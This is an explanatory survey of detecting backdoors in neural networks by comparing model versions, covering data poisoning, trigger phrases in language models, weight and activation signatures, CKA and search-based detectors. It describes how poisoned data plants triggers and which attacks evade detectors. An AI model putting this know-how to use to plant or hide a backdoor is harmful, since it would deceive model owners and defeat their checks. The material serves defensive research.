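# Detecting backdoor insertion by comparing versions of a neural network

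## Backdoors, model versions and the question of what changed

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a learned behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. When the trigger is present, the network gives an output that an attacker chose in advance; otherwise it works as its owner expects. Attackers usually install backdoors by adding altered examples to the training data, so that the network learns the hidden rule along with its ordinary task. Developers tend to save copies of a network during training and often retrain a finished network on new data, so an earlier version of a suspect network often exists. Comparing the two versions is one way to find out whether and when the network acquired a backdoor.

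A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, each an input with its correct answer, and nudges the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Training doesn't check that the answers are right, so if somebody has changed some of them, the network fits the changed ones too.

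### How poisoned data installs a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the attack on a network that classifies pictures of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training pictures, added a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies false labels, such as 5 for a 1. They then added the copies to the training set. That corner is dark in every original picture, so an unmodified digit would not trigger the backdoor by accident. After retraining, the network classified clean digits about as accurately as before, but it classified a 1 with the pattern as a 5.

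They then did the same with American traffic signs. One trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and they falsely labelled stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. To test this on a real sign, they stuck a Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues suggest imagining a backdoored network as two networks side by side. One does the intended task, the other only checks for the trigger, and a final step lets the second overrule the first. The attacker cannot build this, because the user fixes the number and size of the layers, but training on the poisoned data finds weights that let a single network with those layers do both jobs.

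Backdoors in text models work much the same way. Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trains a small language model to answer questions about capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model should still reply Lima. Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of one training example in eight and changed the answers on those examples to agree with the user, right or wrong. The resulting model still replies Lima to ordinary users, but agrees on Quito when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question.

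The bright corner, the yellow square and the phrase are the triggers. The target class is the output the attacker wants on triggered inputs, such as "speed limit". A language model has no fixed list of classes, and Khilar uses "payload" for the behaviour that the trigger switches on. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, 12.5% in the Quartz ledger case. Published rates can differ from this share. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies and left the originals in place, so copying a share p of the pictures makes the poisoned share of the enlarged set p/(1 + p). If p is 0.10, one picture in eleven is poisoned.

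Triggers need not be small or confined to one place. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US intelligence research programme that built 19,264 networks, about half with trojans, to test detection methods. The triggers included coloured polygons, colour filters over the whole picture, and patches that worked only in one position or only on one class of object. The builders also put the class-specific patches on other classes and kept the correct labels, which forced the network to learn the combination of patch and class. Khilar similarly used decoy phrases that share words with the trigger but are paired with honest answers.

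An attacker who does not control the labels can still insert a backdoor by altering only the inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes these as clean-label attacks. They typically need more poisoned examples, but they suit the many real situations where someone else labels the data.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

Two percentages describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly. Khilar measures each on 96 prompts and counts an attack as successful only when the model follows a wrong suggestion. Counting correct suggestions too would inflate the success rate with answers that a model without the backdoor gives anyway.

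A good attack drives the success rate towards 100% and leaves clean accuracy where it was. The reason lies in the loss. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, write the training objective as a clean term plus a poisoned term. If the attacker simply mixes the examples together at poisoning rate r, the average loss is

L = (1 − r) · L_clean + r · L_triggered

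where L_clean is the average over the honest examples and L_triggered the average over the poisoned ones. The clean term is just what an honest developer would minimise. The triggered term concerns inputs that hardly ever occur in ordinary data. Because the two terms pull on different inputs, a network with some spare capacity can make both of them small, and a network with a small clean term will usually do well on a clean test set.

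An attacker has good reason to preserve accuracy on clean inputs, since a customer who checks the model on held-out data would reject one that fell short. In the digit experiments, the error on clean pictures was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and in some runs slightly below it. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger in the traffic-sign experiments, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs alone fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who had an honest network and compared the two on each type of sign might well have noticed the difference. Clean error also rose as they added more poisoned examples to the digit data, which gives an attacker a reason to use no more than the backdoor needs.

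NIST distinguishes backdoors from availability poisoning, which is easier to notice because it aims to ruin a model for every user and usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures.

Testing for the trigger directly would mean guessing it. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about six billion billion possible sequences of that length. Checking all the training data beforehand is no more realistic, at least for large models. Reese and colleagues think modern systems need so much data that almost certainly nobody can validate every example.

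### A model with a history

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. That customer may see only one set of weights and have nothing to compare it with. Pasini and colleagues consider an easier case for the defender, in which a company trains a model on data it trusts and deploys it. The company later gathers more data from user feedback, automated collection or outside suppliers, inspects part of it, and fine-tunes the model, which means continuing the training from the existing weights. Some months later it does this again. Any of those batches could contain poisoned data, but the company still has its old model to compare with the new one.

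A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The reference model is the version that the defender trusts and compares the suspect version against. Subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect's gives the weight difference, ΔW. If the suspect was made by updating the reference directly, ΔW contains every change the update made to the weights, including those from legitimate training and any backdoor. An independently trained network can also serve as a reference, but the weight difference is then much less informative. Reese and colleagues note that networks trained from different random starting points had very different weights, whether or not they contained a backdoor.

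People who compare versions may be asking any of four things, and it is easy to run them together:

- Does this model contain a backdoor?
- Did a backdoor enter between these two versions?
- At which update did it enter?
- Which output, or which trigger, does it concern?

A network can contain a backdoor even if none was inserted between the versions being compared. Gu and colleagues took their poisoned American traffic-sign network and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an innocent user might after downloading it. The backdoor survived, and the new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A user who compared the downloaded network with the retrained one could conclude, correctly, that no backdoor had been inserted in between, and would still have a backdoored network. Comparison finds changes, so it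 can rule out a backdoor only if the reference version is clean.

Without an earlier version, it is hard for a defender to tell whether a model contains a backdoor. Wang's *Neural Cleanse*, which inspects a single trained network, splits the problem into whether the network is infected, which label the attacker is targeting and what the trigger is. Reese and colleagues note that such inspection is difficult because a network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. A trusted earlier version helps, because a fault already present in it did not come from the new data.

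Finding the update that inserted a backdoor requires a series of checkpoints. Comparing only a January version and a June version can show, at best, that the backdoor was inserted some time between them. If an attacker spreads the poisoned data over several batches, there may be no single update responsible.

Identifying a backdoor's output and identifying its trigger are also separate tasks. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares the parts of two networks that determine one class at a time. This can point to the target class but does not recover the trigger, which was a small black diamond in the paper's test on photographs of house numbers. Khilar looks for the words of the trigger phrase, but an auditor who has found one still has to run the model to learn what the phrase does.

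### What the defender has to work with

No realistic defender has a supply of triggered inputs. What else is to hand varies a good deal. Pasini and colleagues assume that the defender keeps the original clean training data, a clean test set and a small vetted sample of the new data. Khilar's auditor has the suspect's weights, the trusted base model and at least five clean fine-tunes of that base, and never runs the suspect, on the view that executing untrusted software is itself a risk. The main families of comparison make different demands:

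| What the defender compares | What this takes | Does the suspect model have to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Access to both models and a set of inputs; no weights | Yes |
| Activations (the values inside the network as it processes an input) | Access to the inside of both models, and clean inputs | Yes |
| Raw weights | Both sets of weights, in matching architectures | No |
| Polynomials computed from the weights (tensor similarity) | Both sets of weights, in networks made of multiplicative layers | No |

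Methods that run the model can detect differences only on the inputs the defender has. Methods that analyze weights don't depend on these inputs, which is a large part of their appeal. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes weight analysis as needing no prior knowledge of the trigger or of the model's outputs. However, different weights can implement the same function, and tensor similarity handles this problem only for a special kind of network.

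Any of these methods may also need other clean models for comparison, which the table leaves out. Every update changes a model, so the size of a change means little until the defender knows how large clean updates usually are. Khilar needs only a handful of clean fine-tunes. Pasini and colleagues simulate clean updates from the trusted data. NIST describes classifiers trained to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, for which the defender must first train thousands of models as training examples.

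### Cosine similarity and the similarity matrix

Most of the comparisons come down to a cosine. Take two lists of numbers of equal length, u and v, and think of each as an arrow from the origin. Their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is what one gets by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is exactly 1, because the cosine ignores length.

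Cosine similarity is also fairly insensitive to small additions. If an update adds a change perpendicular to a weight vector and 5% as long, the cosine between the old and new vectors is still 0.9988. If a backdoor makes up only part of that change, rounding can easily hide its effect on the cosine.

The investigator chooses what goes into the lists. Each list can hold all of a network's weights (the matrix cosine) or its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend the idea to the functions that two networks compute.

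With a series of K checkpoints one can compute the similarity of every pair and arrange the results in a K × K grid. The entry in row i and column j compares checkpoint i with checkpoint j, so the diagonal is all ones and the grid is symmetric about it. Here is an invented case with four checkpoints:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
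| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Checkpoints 1 and 2 resemble each other, as do 3 and 4, but the two pairs have much less in common. In a larger grid, with high similarity shown in a bright colour, such groups appear as bright squares along the diagonal, and the corner where two squares meet marks the update at which something changed. A bright patch far from the diagonal would mean that the model had returned to an earlier state.

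Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues reduce such a grid to one number, the Δ score (unrelated to ΔW). It is the average similarity within the groups before and after an event, minus the average similarity between the two groups. Leaving out the diagonal, the example gives 0.955 − 0.60, or about 0.36. Computing the score requires knowing where the first group ends and the second begins. Researchers who planted the backdoor already know this, but a defender has to read it off the grid or try each possible position.

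Steady drift can also produce a Δ score above zero. Suppose that, among four checkpoints, neighbours have similarity 0.9, those two apart 0.8 and those three apart 0.7. Splitting the four in the middle gives an average similarity of 0.9 within the groups and 0.8 across them, so Δ is 0.1 without any sudden change. Even a sharp edge in the grid could come from a legitimate change of training data, such as the addition of a new class.

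## What poisoned training changes inside a network

Training only has to lower the loss, so a network can implement a backdoor in different ways. In any implementation, some part of the network must respond to the trigger and stay inactive without it. That response must reach the layers that determine the output and outweigh the evidence there for the correct answer, because a stop sign with a yellow square added as a trigger still looks like a stop sign.

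### What the trigger has to overcome

The last layer of a classifier usually receives a list of numbers, z, the features that the earlier layers have computed from the input. It gives each class i the score W_i · z, where W_i is that class's row of weights, and the highest score wins. Adding the trigger changes the features from z to z + Δ. For the target class t to beat the honest class i, the weights must satisfy

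(W_t − W_i) · Δ > (W_i − W_t) · z

The right-hand side is the correct class's lead over the attacker's target class on the clean input. If the network scores a picture 9 as a stop sign and 2 as a speed limit, the trigger has to shift the difference by more than 7 toward the speed limit. A trigger meant to work on any picture has to do this even on those the network classifies most confidently.

Training can do this by making Δ larger, by turning it towards the target class's row, or by changing that row. It tends to do all three at once because each step adjusts every trainable weight that affects the loss. A poisoned update therefore usually changes many weights, including some that didn't need to change for the backdoor to work.

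Some of the changes are visible in individual neurons. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied PreAct-ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In the last convolutional layer, the highest average activation of any neuron was about 0.57 in a clean model and 1.71 in a backdoored one. They then reversed the usual training goal and changed the weights to raise the loss, once on clean pictures and once on triggered ones. The neurons whose weights changed most in one run tended to change most in the other, and this held for all four attacks they tried. So the neurons most involved in the backdoor also seem to help classify clean pictures. The weights need not divide into two separate networks, even though Gu and colleagues' image of two networks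 side by side describes how a backdoored network behaves.

### Following the signal through the layers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each one by a vector, called a token. It also has a summary token, which gathers information from the others and from which the last layer reads the answer. Each block of the network reads the tokens and adds something to them, and the running total is known as the residual stream. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for the trigger in that stream. They took pictures with and without the trigger, recorded the activations at a given layer, and averaged the differences:

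r = average of (activation with trigger − activation without trigger)

What the two versions of a picture share cancels out, so r is the trigger's average effect at that layer. The paper calls r the backdoor direction.

An average difference exists whether or not the network makes any use of it, so they intervened to find out. Across 33 models with working backdoors, adding r to the tokens of clean pictures sent 93.7% of them to the target class. Subtracting it from triggered pictures restored the original label in 53.8% of cases. They also removed the direction from the weights. Every matrix W that writes to the residual stream became

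W_new = W − r rᵀ W

with r scaled to length 1, after which W can no longer write anything along r. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy went only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was the Blended attack, which overlays a faint fixed picture on the whole image, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. For every other attack, success fell below 5%. This is good evidence that the direction plays a causal part in the backdoor. It isn't a defence, though, because finding r requires the trigger.

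The same measurements show at which layer the signal reaches the summary token. With fixed patches such as those of BadNets, adding r to all the tokens worked from the earliest layers, but adding it to the summary token alone had no effect until much later. The early layers had evidently detected the patch but not yet passed that information to the summary token. The signal reached the summary token sooner in subtler attacks, which include WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, BPP, which coarsens its colours, and SSBA, which adds a faint pattern that differs from picture to picture. For SSBA the change came around the fifth or sixth of twelve blocks on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that such triggers leave small marks in every image patch, so each token can detect them separately, whereas detecting a fixed patch depends on position.

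In language models, attention heads do the carrying. For each token that the model generates, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens that came before, and so determines where information comes from. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, measured how alike the heads of Llama 2 are. They took the weights that each head places on the prompt while the model writes its reply, laid them out as one long list (5 generated tokens and 20 prompt tokens would give 100 numbers) and computed the cosine similarity for pairs of heads. They did this for three attacks: a text version of BadNets, HiddenKiller, whose trigger is a sentence structure, and CBA, which scatters the trigger over different parts of the prompt. In the table, 1% of the pairs are more alike than the figure shown:

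| Attack | Clean inputs | Inputs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues suggest that many heads attend to the trigger because it is the simplest available clue to the answer, so their attention patterns end up similar. On clean text, different heads attend to different things.

Jin and colleagues conclude that backdoored models have more similar heads than clean models, but both columns of figures come from backdoored models, so they show what happens when the backdoor is active. Attributing the effect to poisoning would also require giving the same triggered inputs to a clean model, since an odd phrase or sentence structure might make the heads more similar anyway. A defender who compares two versions on clean text has no particular reason to expect a difference. Some heads are very similar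 even on clean text, which is why Jin and colleagues' defence also considers how strongly each head affects the loss.

### Traces in the target class's weights

If a backdoor has to favour one class over all the others, that class's weights are an obvious place to look. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked out what poisoning should do to them. With the usual loss for classifiers, a training step changes a class's row by

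W_i ← W_i + η · average of (y_i − p_i) z

Here η is the learning rate, y_i is 1 if the label is class i and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability the network gives class i. The factor (y_i − p_i) is positive only for examples labelled i, so training adds the features of its own class to an ordinary row and subtracts those of other classes. The attacker labels pictures from every class as t, so the target row also gains features from every class. In many image networks, the last step before this layer is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The features then can't be negative, so the extra additions raise the target row's average weight.

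To decide whether the highest row average stands out, Fields and colleagues divide its lead over the second highest by the full range:

Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

If the averages of eight rows range from −0.02 to 0.03 and the second highest is 0, then Q is 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. This exceeds 0.468, the threshold for an outlier among eight values at 90% confidence. The test needs no data and no earlier version of the model.

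They tested the signature on 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from the US programme that Reese and colleagues describe. When the triggers were coloured polygons, one threshold missed 2% of the backdoored networks and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that applied a colour filter to the whole picture were harder to detect, but the published figures are inconsistent. At a 9% false-alarm rate, the miss rate is 2% in the paper's text but 16.3% in its table of thresholds. The signature also tended to grow with the share of poisoned data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters.

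Poisoning adds examples to the target class, but class size doesn't seem to explain why the target row stands out. In a set of German traffic signs with 210 to 2,250 examples per class, the row stood out whether the attacker targeted the smallest class or the largest.

Reese and colleagues still described the signature in 2026, for triggers that work on every class and features that can't be negative. Outside those conditions, it has worked poorly. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) examined language models that judge whether a program has a security defect or whether two programs do the same thing. Each trigger was either a line of code with no effect or a renamed variable. Q is always 1 when there are only two classes, so they plotted the distribution of each class's weights and looked for a shift. They found no shift in any model,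 although most of the backdoors worked well.

Hussain and colleagues also froze every layer except the last, so poisoning could change only that layer. Four of these models reached attack success rates above 60%, yet the target class's weights still showed no major shift. Unpoisoned models for that task were only about 61% to 64% accurate, so some of the apparent attack successes may be ordinary misclassifications. But any backdoor the poisoned models learned was in the layer being inspected. Hussain and colleagues suspect that larger models spread the effect over more weights and that inconspicuous triggers need smaller changes. The original argument also assumes that the last layer receives non-negative features, which is generally not true of transformers.

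Karayalçin and colleagues looked for traces of backdoors in the early layers. If a backdoor is a shortcut, the output of these layers might point directly along the direction that the last layer uses to score the target class. For each class, they multiplied this direction, c_i, by the output weights W of the first few layers and counted the entries of c_iᵀW whose magnitude exceeded a threshold. The class with the highest count is an outlier if its count exceeds the second-highest by more than three times the standard deviation of the other classes' counts. The calculation takes about a minute per model and needs no data.

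The method worked well for WaNet and BPP over many choices of threshold and number of layers, and its results on SSBA were borderline. It showed no clear sign of a backdoor for TrojanNN, a patch attack. Yet the researchers had disabled TrojanNN, among other attacks, by removing a direction from the weights, so the backdoor was in the weights but left no visible mark in those of the early layers.

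### How far the weights have to move

A cruder idea is to ignore where the weights changed and ask only how much. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, tried to derive a minimum from the backdoor's task. They treat a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs. The honest task has one distribution, D, and the task with triggered inputs and the attacker's labels has another, D′. The backdoor distance is

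d = the largest possible value of (average of h under D − average of h under D′)

where h can be any rule that gives each input–output pair a score from 0 to 1. It is 0 when no rule can tell the two tasks apart and 1 when some rule separates them perfectly. An attacker can shorten the distance by making triggered inputs look more like ordinary ones, or by asking for outputs closer to the honest ones.

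To get from tasks to weights, Tang and colleagues assume that the network's output responds linearly to small changes of its weights. The change in output on an input x is then φ(x) · ΔW, where φ(x) holds the sensitivity of the output to each weight. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

‖ΔW‖ ≥ |change in output| / ‖φ(x)‖

If the backdoor must raise a probability by 0.9 and φ(x) has length 10, the weights must move by at least 0.09. Tang and colleagues' version of this bound covers many inputs at once and replaces the change in output with the backdoor distance.

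This is only the minimum weight change. A backdoor with a small distance could still involve a large change, and an update without a backdoor could exceed the minimum many times over. The linear assumption also holds only approximately for real networks.

They also designed an attack with a short backdoor distance and tested it against two detectors, ABS and TND, on four image datasets. The detectors had to separate 200 clean models from 200 backdoored ones, so guessing would score 50%. They scored between 94.5% and 100% against BadNets, but between 48.75% and 52.25% against the new attack. The theory fits that result but not the result for another attack in the same experiment, which used a separate trigger for each input. That attack had a backdoor distance close to the maximum, yet the detectors scored only 49.75% to 59% against it. ABS looks for single neurons with an outsized influence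 on the answer, and TND compares the disturbances that change a model's predictions, so neither measures the distance between two sets of weights. The experiment shows that attackers can evade these two detectors, but it leaves the bound largely untested.

Later work suggests that the size of a weight change is of little use by itself. Khilar tried using it to choose which layers to inspect, skipping those that had changed much less than in clean fine-tunes. At a quarter of the usual learning rate, the changes were so small that the rule skipped every layer, as it also did for clean models trained at that rate.

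### Is the change in one place?

Many defences are based on the assumption that a backdoor occupies a limited part of the network. Fine-pruning, for instance, removes neurons that clean images barely activate, on the theory that the backdoor uses them, and then retrains the network a little. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of an attack with input-specific triggers from 98.3% to 0.04%, but that of BadNets only from 95.0% to 57.1% and that of Blended from 99.9% to 99.3%. Even the first result is weak evidence for the theory, because retraining on clean data without pruning cut that attack's success rate to 1.7%.

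Khilar's language models provide a more direct test. The statistic used to recover the trigger from their weight changes covers only the matrices that receive the input to the attention and feed-forward parts of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. It recovered part of the trigger phrase for every ordinary backdoor. Khilar then restored all the weights covered by the statistic to their values in the base model. Attack success was still 0.97, which suggests that those weights did not carry the backdoor by themselves.

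A trace is a change that appears when someone inserts a backdoor, while the mechanism is whatever makes the model give the attacker's answer. Finding a trace requires comparing poisoned models with clean ones, but identifying a mechanism requires changing the suspected part and seeing whether the backdoor stops working. Khilar found a trace with no mechanism. Retraining some of one model's layers on clean data had removed its backdoor entirely, but its weights still yielded the trigger as the top candidate.

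The 0.97 doesn't prove that the restored weights did nothing, however, because other weights may have been able to sustain the backdoor without them. Khilar's other experiments suggest this kind of redundancy. No block of four consecutive layers was necessary to the backdoor, and disabling it by resetting layers cumulatively took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models. Restoring the scanned weights left the odd-numbered layers and many other matrices unchanged, and these were evidently enough to keep the backdoor working.

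Khilar weakened the backdoor far more with a much narrower edit, which stopped the first six layers from responding to the direction of the token that the statistic had recovered. Average attack success over 17 models fell from 1.00 to 0.14, although clean accuracy also fell, from 0.87 to 0.82. As Karayalçin and colleagues found in vision transformers, the backdoor extended over many layers but depended heavily on one direction within them. Khilar's result is less clear-cut than theirs, because the same edit with a random token also reduced attack success, to 0.65.

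A positive result from a method that inspects one part of a network can still be good evidence of poisoning. An auditor can detect a poisoned update by finding a trace that clean updates don't leave, without knowing how the backdoor works. The shifts in pre-activation spectra that Pasini and colleagues look for could be such a trace. But a negative result is weak evidence about the rest of the network, and an attacker has some choice about where the backdoor goes. When Khilar froze the first six layers during poisoning, the later layers learned the backdoor instead, and attack success was still 1.00. A defender also can't assume that erasing a trace has repaired the model.

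Methods that compare whole networks don't have to guess where the backdoor is, and redundant copies of its mechanism don't hide it from them. But a small change can be lost among all the other weights. Khilar cites TrojFM, an attack that changes only the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, the vectors that represent those tokens at the model's input. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, these were a tiny share of the weights, yet the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. The cosine similarity between the two models' full sets of weights would barely differ from 1. Comparing what the two models compute avoids this problem if triggered inputs count for enough in the comparison, because a few weights can greatly alter an output.

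## Comparing outputs and activations on test inputs

The most direct way to compare two versions of a model is to give them the same inputs and check whether they respond the same way. How much this reveals depends on which inputs the defender chooses and how they score the agreement.

### Scoring the agreement

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The crudest measure of behavioural similarity is the share of inputs on which both models rank the same class first. By that measure a model hasn't changed even if its confidence in the right answer has dropped from 99% to 51%. The cosine similarity of the two lists of probabilities, or of the two lists of logits, does register such a drop. So does the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of probabilities P and Q is

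KL(P, Q) = sum over all classes i of P_i · log(P_i / Q_i)

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and large when a class that is likely under P is very unlikely under Q. If the first model gives two classes 90% and 10% and the second gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Reversing the order of the models gives 0.51, so a defender has to choose an order and use it for every comparison.

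Activations are harder to compare. The two layers may have different numbers of neurons, and even when they don't, the tenth neuron of one network needn't do the same job as the tenth neuron of the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, get round this by comparing how each network relates the inputs to one another. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes four steps in its usual, linear form:

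1. Run the same n inputs through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives a table X for the first network, with a row per input and a column per neuron, and a table Y for the second.
2. Subtract its average from each column, so that every neuron's mean activation is zero.
3. Take the dot product of every pair of rows in X. The result is an n × n grid, XXᵀ, of how alike the inputs are inside the first network. Do the same for Y.
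4. Compute the cosine between the two grids, treating each as one long list.

The last two steps shorten to a single formula:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose there are three inputs and each layer has one neuron, with centred activations of 1, 0 and −1 in the first network and 1, 1 and −2 in the second. The first network places the second input halfway between the other two, while the second network doesn't separate it from the first input at all. CKA is 3²/(2 × 6), or 0.75. Multiplying the second network's activations by ten, or reversing their signs, leaves the score at 0.75.

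In general, CKA stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated or reflected, which includes shuffling its neurons, or all scaled by one factor, but it changes when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they proved that an index unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same score to any representation with at least as many neurons as inputs, barring degenerate cases. Such an index is useless for wide layers. They also trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the corresponding layer. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, but only 15.1% with the best method based on canonical correlation.

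A defender looking for a backdoor needs to detect a small difference between two networks that mostly behave the same. CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that removed principal components (independent directions of variation) from a network's activations. CKA with the original activations was still high after accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. A backdoor could likewise alter activations in directions where they hardly vary on clean inputs, which would leave CKA close to 1.

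A low score isn't conclusive either. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that if two sets of activations are identical except for a single input, moving that input's activations far enough away brings the CKA close to zero. The network's output stays the same if the next layer doesn't respond to the direction of the move. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also constructs pairs of networks that compute the same function but whose CKA tends to zero.

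*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that when neurons far outnumber inputs, the standard CKA score tends towards 1 even for unrelated random activations. This happens because random points in a very high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart, so the two grids are nearly identical. A corrected version, which ranges from −1 to 1, avoids this problem and is the better choice for a defender with a few dozen vetted inputs. Either CKA score is best judged against the scores of pairs of clean models on the same inputs.

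### The odds of hitting the trigger

Suppose that a fraction p of the inputs a defender might draw carry the trigger. The chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each test input has a probability p of one in a million of containing the trigger, a million tests will miss it about 37% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one hit takes about three million tests, or roughly 3/p for any small p. A test set of 10,000 pictures would have a 1% chance of containing the trigger.

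The probability p that an ordinary input triggers the backdoor may be even lower than one in a million. For Gu and colleagues' digit backdoor, p was zero, so no number of ordinary digits would have triggered it. A small p doesn't make a backdoor less dangerous, because an attacker can add the trigger to an input deliberately.

Even if a test input triggers the backdoor, the defender must still notice it. In an average over a million inputs, a complete disagreement between the two versions on one input has a weight of only one millionth. Inspecting the largest disagreements individually would help, but legitimate retraining also changes some answers, so some of those disagreements will not come from a backdoor.

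Clean inputs can still be useful, because learning a backdoor can slightly shift a model's responses to them, and a defender may be able to detect the shift without seeing a trigger. Pasini and colleagues look for this shift in activation statistics, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues measured how much it affects behavioural similarity in their house-number networks. These are passive comparisons, in which the defender fixes the inputs beforehand and measures agreement on them.

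In an active comparison, the defender uses the models to search for inputs on which they disagree. The search works much like training, except that the program holds the weights fixed and changes the input in small steps. After each step, it measures the disagreement and works out which change to each part of the input, such as a pixel, would increase it. This can find inputs that would never occur in a random sample. The search is easiest with images, because pixel values vary continuously, and harder with text, because the program has to swap whole tokens.

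### Lie Detector: searching for a disagreement

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an active comparison method for customers who pay others to train their models. The customer gives the same task to two independent providers, either of whom may have poisoned the data, and gets back two models. The customer doesn't need a trusted reference model, but does need some clean data, about 1,000 examples for the search and 10% of the clean training set for a later check.

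The search begins with a candidate trigger in two parts, a pattern and a mask. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how much of the pattern replaces the original picture:

x′ = mask · pattern + (1 − mask) · x

A program then adjusts both parts to meet three aims at once. It looks for a trigger that pushes the suspect model's outputs towards an attacker's target, that lowers the CKA between the two models' activations on the altered pictures, and that is small. The idea is that a real trigger should do the first two together, since it activates something in one model that the other lacks. (The published formula adds 1 − CKA to a total that the program minimises, which would pull the models together, but the accompanying text makes clear that the aim is to drive them apart.)

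Wang and colleagues compute CKA at the fourth and last group of layers, where they found the widest gap between clean and backdoored models. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, CKA in this group was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones, compared with 0.974 and 0.945 in the first group. The researchers suggest that triggers distort the more abstract features of later layers. That would explain a low CKA on triggered inputs, but not on clean ones.

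The search can succeed even without a backdoor, because ordinary networks also have adversarial patterns, small changes to the input that flip the answer although nobody planted them. To tell the two apart, the customer fine-tunes both models on the clean data and tries the recovered trigger again. If its success rate has fallen by more than 20 percentage points, the customer classifies the model as backdoored, on the theory that clean training weakens a backdoor more than an accidental pattern. In a test on six models, the search alone wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models, and adding this check reduced that to zero without losing any detections.

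The theory behind the check may not hold for every backdoor. The Blended attack, for instance, survived fine-pruning almost intact in Lin and colleagues' tests, even though that defence includes retraining on clean data. If the recovered trigger had been as durable, the 20-point rule would have classified the model as clean. But Wang and colleagues report detecting every Blended model among their image classifiers, so either their fine-tuning was harsher or the triggers they recovered were less durable than the real one.

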